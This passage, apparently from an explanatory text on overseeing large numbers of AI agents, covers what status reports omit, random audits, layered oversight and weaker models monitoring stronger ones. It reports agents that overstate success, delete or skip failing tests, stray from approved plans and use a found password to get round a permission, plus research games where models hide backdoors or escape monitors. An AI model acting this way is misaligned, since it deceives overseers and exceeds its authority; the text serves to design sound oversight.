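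- The engineer has time to act. If reports come once an hour, and reading one and responding takes ten minutes, a problem can run for 70 minutes. The engineer's picture of the job also has to keep track of time. Ngo and Seow warn that designers whose high-level model loses track of the clock often have to go back to the detailed one to make sure that they have specified deadlines correctly.

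## What status reports leave out

A report can be sufficient for an overseer's decision and still omit almost everything that happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' closing reports with logs of their actions in 5,115 sessions with real developers. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Reports are meant to leave some actions out, since a report that covered every action would be as long as the log. Omissions cause problems because particular things tend to be left out.

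Suppose an insurer has 200 AI agents that each settle 50 travel claims a day. Every evening their supervisor receives a form that gives the average payout and the number of claims paid, refused and passed to a person, with a line for comments.

### Averages that hide rare events

The average payout is usually £300. One day an agent misreads a decimal point and pays £30,000 instead of £300. Spread over 10,000 claims, the extra £29,700 raises the day's average by £2.97. If single payouts have a standard deviation of £400, the daily average varies by chance with a standard deviation of £4, so a rise of £2.97 gives the supervisor no reason to investigate.

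A line for the day's largest payout would expose this mistake but not ten wrongly refused claims. Those refusals may matter a great deal to ten families, but they barely change any figure on the form.

### Patterns across two records

Agent 12 pays a customer for a stolen camera, and Agent 140 pays the same customer for the same camera under a different policy. Each record looks fine by itself. The day's claims form about 50 million pairs, too many for a person to compare. A computer could find the match in seconds by sorting the claims by serial number, but only if the agents pass on the serial numbers.

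Two records can together fully reveal a problem even when neither contains any information about it alone. Suppose one agent enters an amount in pounds or dollars, with equal odds, and a second agent independently reads it as one or the other, also with equal odds. The payment is wrong whenever the two differ. Either agent's choice alone provides zero bits of information about the error, because the chance of an error is still 50% once that choice is known. The two choices together provide one bit, which is enough to determine whether the payment is wrong.

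*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a 2025 Anthropic post by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives an example from monitoring AI users. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single request looks the same in both cases, so only the pattern across many requests reveals the click farm.

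### Events with no place on the form

Suppose an agent handling an insurance claim lacks permission to open a hospital letter. It finds an employee's password in a shared folder, uses it to open the letter, and settles the claim correctly. Its status report shows only that one more claim was paid. The comments line would reveal the use of the password only if the agent thought it worth mentioning. Adding a field for borrowed passwords wouldn't reveal other workarounds that agents might find later.

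An open-ended instruction can help a monitor catch harms that nobody listed. Sumers and colleagues gave their monitoring model a list of harms to look for, but also told it to flag any other plainly harmful use. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list hadn't covered. Anyone would recognise those attempts as dangerous, though, whereas an agent opening a letter looks like ordinary work unless the monitor has information on whose password the agent used.

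### How a result was reached

Two agents refuse similar claims, and both report that the policy excludes them. One agent read the policy, and the other guessed from the customer's postcode. If both are right this time, their reports are identical, but the supervisor would want to stop only the agent that guessed.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied "delegation failures", in which an agent handles a task in a way its user didn't want, even if it finishes the job. They found 4,367 posts describing such failures among 163,487 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI agents, and identified 23 kinds. One user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it set the tests to be skipped. Another approved a plan, and the agent did something else without saying so.

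The researchers also asked 73 experienced users to rate written examples of failures. The kinds of failure that users rated as more serious were generally the ones they expected to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61. They rated getting round a security control as the most serious, at 4.2 out of 5. These ratings reflect expectations and don't measure how often people miss real failures. Users who had experienced a failure tended to rate it as milder and easier to notice.

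In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much coding agents tell the reader about their work. They had an AI model answer 4,799 questions about 37 coding tasks, on topics such as failed attempts, decisions and remaining risks. The model scored 52% when given only the agents' reports, 74% when given everything displayed in the terminal, which was about four times as long, and 93% when given the full record. At the end of the 30 tasks in which the agent's fix passed hidden tests, the gap between reports and full record was still 35 points, so good work doesn't guarantee an informative report.

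More than half of the missing information was about things the reports mentioned too vaguely. One report mentioned a test of a database tool but didn't identify the two scripts the agent had written for it or explain what each one did. Mentioning these things again without detail made no measurable difference. Scores rose by 19 points when the evidence behind them was added, though the researchers could see the right answers when they chose that evidence.

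The comparison favours the full record because the questions came from it, and no supervisor needs to know the name of every script. But there was still a gap of 36 points on the questions that two AI models, working separately, both judged would matter to a supervisor.

### What was done and what was reported

An agent reports that it emailed all 50 of its claimants, although the mail server rejected three of the messages. This is worse than leaving the line blank, because the overseer might have asked about a blank.

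In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports against records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They also collected 339 such claims that agents had admitted to when users objected, and 69% of these overstated success. In one case, an agent promised that its change would create missing database tables. The agent had made the change, but the code it relied on discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment. The user discovered the failure after restarting the server and getting the same errors. Resolving such a problem took an average of 4.3 more turns from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's running time.

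Severe cases are much rarer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce, covered 8,600 coding sessions, some public and some Transluce's own. An AI judge looked for overselling of success and marked it as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then announced that it had converted the tests, much as subagent 31 did with the refund test in the payment job. The agent's recorded reasoning mentions the deletion.

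The 37% and 1.8% figures are compatible because Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim, however minor. But the figures support each other less than they might seem to, because the public sessions in Zhang's study came from SWE-chat, a collection that Yang and colleagues and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used, and most SWE-chat sessions ran on a single tool, Claude Code.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an agent that reported "All tests pass" after only searching through the test files, never running them. They also found that the further agents strayed from their stated plans, the more their reports resembled the plan rather than the work. An overseer who approved the plan may therefore feel reassured by a matching report when the agent has strayed far from it.

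### Why a later summary can't fill the gaps

The supervisor might hope that a cleverer model could read the reports and work out what is missing. The data-processing inequality limits how far this can go. Let S be what happened, Y a report about it, and Z anything that a person or a model produces from Y alone. Then

I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;Y)

where I is mutual information, as before. To prove this, work out in two ways how much Y and Z together reveal about S:

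I(S;Y) + I(S;Z|Y) = I(S;Z) + I(S;Y|Z)

Since Z comes only from Y, it adds no information about S once Y is known, so I(S;Z|Y) is zero. Mutual information is never negative, so I(S;Y|Z) is at least zero. Therefore, I(S;Y) is at least as large as I(S;Z).

Suppose an agent either pays or refuses a claim, and either reads the policy or guesses, with all four combinations equally likely. The full record gives 2 bits of information about what happened, while a report of "paid" or "refused" gives 1 bit. If another model expanded that one word into three pages, including a convincing passage on how carefully the agent studied the policy, the pages would still give at most 1 bit. If the model mixed up "paid" and "refused" one time in ten, they would give only 0.53 bits. When reports pass through several layers of oversight, more information can be lost each time they are rewritten.

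Processing the reports later can still be useful despite the inequality. A model can sort or translate a thousand reports, which makes their information easier to use. It can also make a good guess about what a report leaves out, based on general knowledge of how such agents behave, but the guess will be the same for every agent that sent the same report.

The inequality also doesn't apply if the supervisor consults another source, such as by opening the record, comparing the reports with bank statements, or asking the agent. When Xu and colleagues put their questions directly to the agents that had done the work, the agents scored 94%. A supervisor could therefore still get most of what the reports lacked by asking, but only if they knew there was something to ask about.

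### Reporters with aims of their own

A careless reporter leaves things out at random or from habit. A reporter may also want the overseer to make a different choice than the overseer would make with full knowledge. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much such a reporter can credibly convey when the reporter can send any message without penalty and nobody can verify it.

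Suppose a subagent can work out exactly how many minutes of testing its code needs, and every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The overseer wants to allow exactly that long, but the subagent is biased toward a longer time by a fraction b of the whole range, so b = 0.05 means five extra minutes. If the overseer believed exact figures, the subagent would add five to the true one. An overseer who expected this would subtract five, but then the subagent would add ten, so no exact figure can be credible.

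A subagent that wants b more time than it needs can still report its need truthfully in rough terms. Suppose it can report "short", "medium" or "long", each message stands for a range of times, and the overseer allows the midpoint of the reported range. A subagent whose need lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges must find both messages equally good, or subagents near the boundary would gain by misreporting. Its preferred time is b above the boundary, so the midpoint of the upper range must be as far above that time as the midpoint of the lower range is below it. This requires the upper range to be longer than the lower one by 4b.

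Each range is thus 4b longer than the one before. If there are N ranges and the shortest has length ℓ, together they fill the scale when

Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

Since ℓ has to be positive, N different messages can be credible only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1

| Bias b | Extra minutes the subagent wants | Most messages that can be credible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.12 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 1 |

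With b = 0.05, three messages give 0.6 on the left-hand side and four give 1.2, so three is the limit. "Short" then covers needs of up to about 13 minutes, "medium" up to about 47, and "long" the rest. With b = 0.25, even two messages give exactly 1, which is too much, so only one message remains and it gives the overseer no information.

A longer form doesn't help. Twenty pages from the subagent with a bias of 0.05 would still convey only one of three ranges. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes, remarks that the messages could just as well be the names of football teams. The limit is also a best case, because the overseer might ignore every message, and then the subagent has no reason to send informative ones. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such outcomes exist and supplied a correct one, so the theorem stands.)

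Language models don't yet seem to behave this way. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as the biased sender. One often broke the required format, but the other seven conveyed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the theory allows. They mostly stated the true value plus their bias, so a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it. Some of the models could report ranges when given the right number of them, but none did so unprompted.

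This is only mildly reassuring. The receiver in the test could learn the correction from a log of true values, so vagueness would have lowered the models' scores. As Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge, the test can't show what models do when vagueness benefits them. An overseer also needs something like that log to learn how much a subagent exaggerates, which means comparing some of the subagent's reports with the full records. Once the overseer can check claims this way, the limit on credible messages no longer strictly applies.

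### Summaries that lead back to the record

One precaution is to have subagents save important results to files, so that the results aren't distorted when passed through the lead agent. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes this practice in a tool that searches for information. According to The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, the lead agent would also have to reconstruct citations from memory, because the sources have been condensed several times by the time it drafts its report. A separate agent therefore goes back to the original documents and attaches each claim to its source.

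Sumers and colleagues describe a monitoring system that works in two stages. First, a model summarizes each exchange between a user and Claude, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. The second stage combines hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, into an account that describes what the user is doing and rates how harmful it looks. Combining the summaries allows the system to detect a click farm. The account also cites particular exchanges so that a human reviewer can open the originals.

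Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared a set of the first-stage summaries with the original exchanges. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough for deciding whether the use was harmful, and 98% complete enough. Those are good figures for a model from 2024, but they apply to single exchanges. Sumers and colleagues say the quality of the combined accounts is harder to measure because these contain broader inferences.

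Reviewers also read a random sample of a user's prompts, but only after they had agreed that the account of that user looked suspicious. This guards against false accusations, but it can't reveal a harmful user if the account of them looks innocent, since nobody reads that user's prompts. Sumers and colleagues chose this design partly to protect the privacy of users who have done nothing wrong. An insurer has less reason to limit its reading of its own agents' records this way, although those records do contain customers' medical letters.

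### Reading a random sample in full

The main remedy for what reports omit is to choose some records at random, regardless of how their reports look, and read them in full. Overseers should choose the records after the agents have finished, so that no agent can know which ones will be read.

If a fraction p of the records contains a fault, the chance that n random records include at least one is

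1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of records contain a fault, an overseer needs to read at least 149 randomly chosen records to have a 95% chance of finding it. For a fault in a fraction p of records, the number needed is about 3 ÷ p.

| Share of records with the fault | Records to read for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

For large groups, the number of records to read hardly depends on the group's size. It is 148 for 10,000 claims and 149 for 10 million. But in a small group like the payment job's 50 records, the engineer would have to read nearly all of them to be fairly sure of finding a single bad one.

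These figures are for a reader who always recognises the fault on sight. A reader who spots it only 70% of the time needs 213 records instead of 149. At ten minutes per insurance claim, reading 149 records takes about 25 hours. If each record took three and a half hours, as in the payment job, reading 149 would take about 13 working weeks.

An AI model can read the records that people don't have time for. Yang and colleagues built a detector that checks each claim in a report against the record. On 419 reports that people had labelled, it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points higher than the same model with a one-sentence instruction. Someone still has to read a random sample to know how far to trust the detector on new work, particularly if it runs on the same model as the agents it checks.

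Reading the sampled claims in full can reveal the borrowed password, the guess from the postcode and the three emails that never arrived. It is very unlikely to reveal the camera, because both of the customer's claims would have to be in the sample. When the sample is 149 of the day's 10,000 claims, the chance of that is about 1 in 4,500. To find cases like this, the supervisor would do better to choose customers at random and read everything that any agent did for each of them.

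Even an overseer who reads every record depends on what the records contain. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than its authors had expected.

A clean sample can also leave many faults undetected. If the supervisor reads 149 records and finds nothing wrong, the fault rate is probably below 2%, but 2% of 10,000 claims a day is 200 faults. That may be tolerable if the faults are clumsy letters, but the sample gives almost no information about an error that could ruin the company.

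Suppose that once in a million claims an agent attaches the whole customer database to an email. At 3.65 million claims a year, this would happen three or four times each year. A supervisor who reads 149 random records every day would find one of these leaks about once in 18 years, and only after the email had been sent. Risk-based sampling helps if dangerous claims look different beforehand, but the claims that lead to leaks may not. To stop the leaks, the insurer needs a control that covers every claim, such as a filter on outgoing attachments or access limits that let agents look up one customer at a time and give them no way to export the rest.

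## Oversight in layers

Suppose a tax office has 1,000 AI agents answering taxpayers' letters, far more than its director could follow. The director can appoint overseers to watch the agents, and further overseers to watch those. If each overseer has 10 subordinates, 100 overseers watch the agents, 10 watch the 100, and the director watches the 10. Counting the director, that makes 111 overseers in three layers. If each could handle 32 subordinates, the office would need 33 overseers in two layers, again counting the director.

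With s subordinates to each overseer, N agents need about

N/s + N/s² + N/s³ + … = N/(s − 1)

overseers. When s is 10, nine-tenths of them are in the bottom layer, so the upper layers cost little. A million agents would need only six layers, and still nobody would have more than 10 subordinates. But in the three-layer office, the director's instructions pass through two other overseers before they reach an agent, and news of a bad letter passes through the same two on its way back.

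### What gets lost between layers

In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson argued that losses along such chains limit how large a firm can grow. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) recount in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. In one, 18 people each copied the previous person's drawing, starting from a picture of an owl, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. People in such chains often believed they had passed on everything important.

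Williamson measured control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If each layer passes on 90% of what the layer above intended, 81% remains after two layers and 73% after three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). For example, the director might want to waive the penalty for people who were ill when their tax returns were due, but the agents might waive it for anyone who is ill now. Williamson expected some loss even if everyone shared the director's aims, and more if they didn't.

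Suppose an agent's daily work is worth £10 when it does exactly what the director intends, and the agent costs £6 a day including its share of the overseers. Its work is worth £7.29 with three layers, £6.56 with four and £5.90 with five. The office should stop at four layers, or 10,000 agents, because a fifth would make every agent run at a loss. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009), a survey of economists' work on the subject, explains that in Williamson's model the best size is finite whenever some control is lost at each layer.

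If the loss per layer never changed, the director would do best to have as few layers as possible. But fewer layers means more subordinates per overseer, and an overseer with an eight-hour day has 48 minutes for each of 10 subordinates and only 15 for each of 32. In Williamson's extended model, the fraction that survives each layer is e^(−ks²), where s is the number of subordinates per overseer and k sets how quickly the fraction falls as s rises. The last column below uses this formula, with k chosen so that an overseer with 10 subordinates passes on 90%.

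| Subordinates per overseer | Layers | Overseers for 1,000 agents | Control left if each layer keeps 90% | Control left under Williamson's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,001 | 35% | 96% |
| 5 | 5 | 251 | 59% | 88% |
| 10 | 3 | 111 | 73% | 73% |
| 32 | 2 | 33 | 81% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 90% | 0% |

Neither column can be right for every office, because a constant loss implies that one person should watch all 1,000 agents directly, and the formula implies that control is greatest when there are as many overseers as agents. Mookherjee notes that Williamson's prediction that larger firms will have more layers and fewer subordinates per overseer seems to depend on that formula. To choose between 10 and 32 subordinates per overseer, the director could measure how much control each layer keeps under each arrangement. If each layer keeps 90% with 10 subordinates, three layers keep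 about 73%, so two layers with 32 are better only if each keeps more than 85.4%, the square root of 73%.

AI agents can avoid some of the loss by forwarding an instruction word for word or opening the director's original file. The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued that good monitoring can stop errors from piling up. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because a copy can't be more faithful than its original. Their objection holds when each person sees only the previous copy, as with a drawing passed along a chain, but an overseer who has access to the original can repair a bad copy. Forwarding doesn't help with reports going up, which have to be shortened for the director to read them at all.

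Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also simulated organisations in which the quality of communication varies over time. They concluded that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, meaning its leaders no longer have the information to work out what is wrong. Anything that fluctuates at random and can't recover from falling too low will fall too low sooner or later, so how long it takes, which could be weeks or centuries, matters more than the result itself.

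### Checks that nobody sees coming

Calvo and Wellisz (1978) replied to Williamson in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* that the loss depends on how supervisors monitor people. Suppose human clerks answered the letters and worked only when they had to. If they can see a supervisor coming, they work only while the supervisor is there, so each hour of work requires an hour of supervision. The supervisors also work only while someone watches them, so each hour of supervision requires another hour from the layer above, and so on up to the director. The office therefore can't get more hours of work from its clerks than the director personally spends watching, however many layers it has.

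Unannounced checks change this. Suppose skipping a day's work is worth £20 to a clerk, and a supervisor checks one of 10 clerks at random each day. If a clerk caught idle loses £250, idleness costs £25 on average, so all 10 clerks work. The same arrangement keeps the supervisors and their own supervisors working. Calvo and Wellisz proved that a firm can then add layers without limit, provided an owner with one layer of workers earns more than they would by working alone. But the penalty must rise with the number of clerks per supervisor. With 32 clerks, it must be above £640.

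Economists have disagreed about this proof. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn hold that Camacho and White (1981) refuted it mathematically in *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size*. Mookherjee treats it as sound and describes two later models in which its result holds under more realistic assumptions. A third model, by Yingyi Qian, restores the limit by assuming that each supervisor's lack of effort directly reduces output, but Mookherjee objects that the model doesn't explain why this would happen.

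Calvo and Wellisz dealt with agents working less hard than they should, while Williamson was also concerned with instructions being distorted as they pass between layers. An unannounced check may show an overseer that an agent has misunderstood the rule on illness, but it doesn't help the agent understand it. Calvo and Wellisz's result therefore applies more directly to agents that might behave well only when they can tell that someone is checking than to agents that misunderstand their instructions.

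Layers also create the risk that a supervisor and a worker will collude, as the economist Jean Tirole pointed out in 1986. In his model, the supervisor sometimes finds proof that the worker had an easy job, and the worker can bribe the supervisor to hide it from the owner. The owner can prevent this by rewarding the supervisor for handing over the proof. In one of the later models that Mookherjee describes, the owner instead gives supervisors overlapping areas and compares their reports. The tax office could do this with little extra work by sending a few of the same letters to two AI overseers without telling either about the overlap.

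### Coordinating teams without knowing their work

Subordinates who work hard and understand their orders can still get in one another's way. In their 1970 book *Theory of Hierarchical, Multilevel Systems*, the systems theorists Mihajlo Mesarovic, Donald Macko and Yasuhiko Takahara asked what a coordinator has to tell several subsystems so that each, by pursuing its own goal, also serves the goal of the whole.

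In one method, the coordinator predicts what each subsystem will receive from the others, and each subsystem plans accordingly. The plans are compatible if the predictions are correct. In another method, each subsystem requests inputs from the others, and the coordinator adjusts the subsystems' goals until the requests match what the others would choose to supply.

Suppose a records team finds old files for a disputes team. Finding x thousand files a day takes x² points of effort, and y thousand files are worth 12y − y²/2 points to the disputes team. The director sets a price of p points per thousand files, which the disputes team pays to the records team. The records team then does best by offering p/2 thousand files, and the disputes team does best by asking for 12 − p thousand.

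| Price | Files offered (thousands) | Files wanted (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |

At a price of 8, the teams agree on 4,000 files, which also gives the office the most benefit after costs. The director found it by comparing two numbers in each round, without learning how either team does its work. The method can fail if costs jump instead of rising smoothly, or if a team misstates its wishes to move the price.

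### How much hierarchy is enough

In 1979 the Finnish cybernetician Arvid Aulin proposed a law of requisite hierarchy, which holds that the weaker and less certain the available regulators are, the more layers it takes to get the same result, if that result is possible at all. In the terms of Ashby's law, if the disturbances carry 12 bits and each layer can remove at most 3 of the bits left by the layer below, the office needs four layers. If each layer could remove 6 bits, it would need two.

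Under the condition at the end of Aulin's law, an office can't make up for useless overseers by adding more layers of them, since a layer that responds at random removes nothing. The law also implies that an office whose agents improve should be able to remove layers.

Stafford Beer's viable system model describes what the layers should do. Beer, the management theorist who wrote about attenuation and amplification, gave every organisation five functions:

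- Some units do the work, such as the teams that answer letters.
- A coordinating function keeps those units from clashing, for example through shared templates and timetables.
- Another function manages the present. It divides resources among the units and sends auditors to look at their work directly.
- A fourth looks outside and ahead, for instance at next year's tax law.
- The last sets policy and settles conflicts between present and future needs.

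Each working unit contains the same five functions on a smaller scale, and so do the units inside it. A team can therefore deal with most of its own problems, and the layer above handles only the rest.

Beer also wanted an alarm that bypasses the layers. He called it algedonic, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure, and Telukunta and colleagues describe it as a signal of severity that reaches whoever is accountable unfiltered. Suppose an agent discovers that the office is sending people's tax records to the wrong addresses. If each of three layers passes on the warning 90% of the time, the director hears of it 73% of the time. Adding a direct line that works 80% of the time, independently of the layers, raises this to 95%.

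The direct line is useful only if it carries few alarms. If each of the 1,000 agents raised one false alarm every 50 days, the director would get 20 a day and might soon stop reading them. In Cybersyn, the system that Beer designed for Chile's state industries in the early 1970s, each level had a set time to solve a problem before the alarm moved up to the next. This delay keeps quickly fixed problems from reaching higher levels, but it is too long when an agent is about to do something irreversible.

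### Passing up only the hard cases

The economist Luis Garicano published a model of management by exception in 2000. Workers in the model learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to specialists, who pass what they can't solve to even rarer specialists. Learning takes time and effort, so teaching every worker to solve a problem that comes up once a year would be wasteful.

How many workers a specialist can support depends on how often they ask for help. If a specialist has T minutes a day, each worker meets m problems a day and passes on a fraction q of them, and each question takes h minutes, the number is

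n = T ÷ (m × q × h)

Suppose each of the tax office's 1,000 agents answers 10 letters a day and passes on 5% of them, and each letter passed on takes an overseer 10 minutes. An overseer with 480 minutes a day can then support 96 agents, so the office needs 11 overseers. If the overseers settle nine in ten of the 500 letters they receive, 50 go up to a tax expert, who needs a little over eight hours to answer them. Without the overseers, the office would need 11 tax experts.

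Garicano's model predicts that workers will ask for help more and learn less when communication becomes easier, and do the opposite when learning becomes easier. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014), a later survey, reports that early studies of real firms confirmed many of the main implications of such models.

Management by exception works only if subordinates recognize the cases they can't handle. If the agents confidently get another 1% of letters wrong, 100 bad letters a day never reach the overseers or the expert. Adding a layer at the top wouldn't help, because it would see only the letters that agents had escalated. The office would need something like Beer's auditors, who look at the work directly.

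### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

The office could use AI models for most of its 111 overseers. A model can read every letter if somebody pays for the computing, so bandwidth becomes much less of a problem. The main limit is then competence, especially when the agents are more capable than the overseer.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between two players. A "Guard" tries to catch a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. They rated both with the Elo system from chess, in which a Guard with rating G beats a Houdini with rating H with probability

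1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A player 400 points behind wins one game in 11. Engels and colleagues took their measure of each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once the model has mastered the game. They had models play four games. The last column gives the estimated success rate for overseeing a model 400 points ahead in general ability, using the best number of steps (explained below).

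| Game | What the overseer has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find the secret killer among them | Both sides improved, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two models argue for opposite ones | Judges improved, debaters didn't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a flaw that another model has hidden in a program | Both sides improved, the hiders faster | 10.0% |
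| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping a fictional company over five simulated months | Monitors improved, escapers hardly did | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge could be right half the time by guessing. In Backdoor Code, the stronger hiders won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they were better at deceiving the auditor.

The steps come from nested scalable oversight, a proposal in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on. Smaller steps make each game easier for the Guard, but it has to win every one, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

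Suppose the final model is 800 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, and a Guard has a 600-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, perhaps because the flaws are hard to hide. Suppose also that each extra point of general ability adds one point to either player's rating in the game. If the 800-point gap is divided into n equal steps, the Houdini's lead in each game is 800/n − 600 points.

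| Steps | Chance of winning each game | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 91% | 68% |
| 10 | 95% | 61% |

Four steps are best. If equally capable players had an even chance, one step would be best and would succeed only 1% of the time. Engels and colleagues proved that one step is always best in that case if both players gain equally from ability. Nesting therefore doesn't improve oversight that gives the overseer no advantage at equal ability. In their games of Mafia, Debate and Wargames, more steps helped as the capability gap widened. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a moderate gap and one for a very large gap, because the hiders gained more from ability than the auditors did.

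Engels and colleagues tested only single games, then calculated the figures for several steps by multiplying the chances for each step as though the steps were independent. But one step's failure could make the next more or less likely to fail. The models were also following a prompt that told them to deceive, and were much weaker than today's. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and the debaters always opposed each other, whereas capable models might cooperate to fool the judge. When the Guard wins a game, it has caught one attempt, which isn't a good enough reason to trust the losing model as the next overseer. This problem is harder to fix by improving the games.

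Repeating the process also increases the overall risk of failure. If a company went through the whole process every month, with a 10% chance of failure each time, it would more likely than not have failed at least once by the end of the seventh month.

### When two overseers count as one

The office might instead have two AI overseers check each letter. If each misses 10% of the bad letters and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. If they miss exactly the same letters, they still miss 10%. The middle column below assumes that half of each overseer's misses are letters that no such overseer would catch.

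| Overseers | Misses if independent | Misses if half are shared | Misses if all are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.0% | 10% |

Adding a less accurate overseer can therefore help more than adding a second copy of the first, which could not reduce missed letters as much. If the new overseer misses 20% of bad letters, but independently of the first, the share that gets past both falls from 10% to 2%.

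Language models tend to share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On questions with three wrong options, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. When both models were wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more often, even if they had different designs and came from different companies.

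When one model marks another's work, errors the two share distort its judgments. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. A judge also marks down a stronger model's correct answers on questions the judge gets wrong. An AI overseer in a middle layer could therefore approve the errors it shares with its agents and send back some of their best work.

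Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure of similarity that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. All nine AI judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. One Qwen judge gave a small Qwen model 71% and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on a test with known answers, 51% to 41%. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If that continues, AI overseers will become less independent as people come to rely on them more.

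Both studies used mostly multiple-choice questions, and neither measured how often two monitors miss the same misbehaviour. Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, so it can't be used directly in the table above. To get a figure for the table, the office would have to plant bad letters and count how many both overseers miss.

Taking a vote among models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. An office that cared only about catching bad letters could hold any letter that at least one overseer flagged. But if each of 15 overseers independently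 flagged 5% of good letters by mistake, the office would hold 54% of its good letters.

### The same agents in a different organisation

The way agents are organised can affect how many problems they solve, even when the agents stay the same. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 23 research-level mathematics problems with agents that all ran on GPT-6.1 Sol. Agents working independently solved 35% of the problems, and a team of four solved 57%. An organisation that worked in phases, exploring alternative ideas and having a team check each promising answer, solved 78%. Agents in simpler systems tended to stick with one line of reasoning.

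The test had so few problems that these percentages represent only 8, 13 and 18 solutions. The five-problem difference between the team and the phased organisation could be luck, but the ten-problem difference between the phased organisation and the independent agents is harder to attribute to luck. In another test, ProgramLab, the same ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure scored up to 13 points higher, and which one was better depended on the task.

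More organisation can also waste money. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams at building software, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and only Sol at medium effort showed a statistically significant difference in score. Vals AI suggests buyers also consider paying for more reasoning by one agent. In Anthropic's game-building experiments, a chief executive agent likewise made little difference.

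People may not design these organisations for much longer. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes that he used to expect people to work out carefully how groups of agents should divide their work, but now thinks AI can learn to do this. That may well be true for getting letters answered. But a director who lets a lead agent arrange the layers has good reason to set up the alarm line and random audits personally, because they must also catch the lead agent's own mistakes.

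## How many people one manager can supervise

The director of the tax office had to choose between 10 and 32 subordinates per overseer. Managers of people face the same choice, and management writers call the number of subordinates per manager the span of control. For decades, many of these writers believed there was one right number, around five.

### Three to six subordinates

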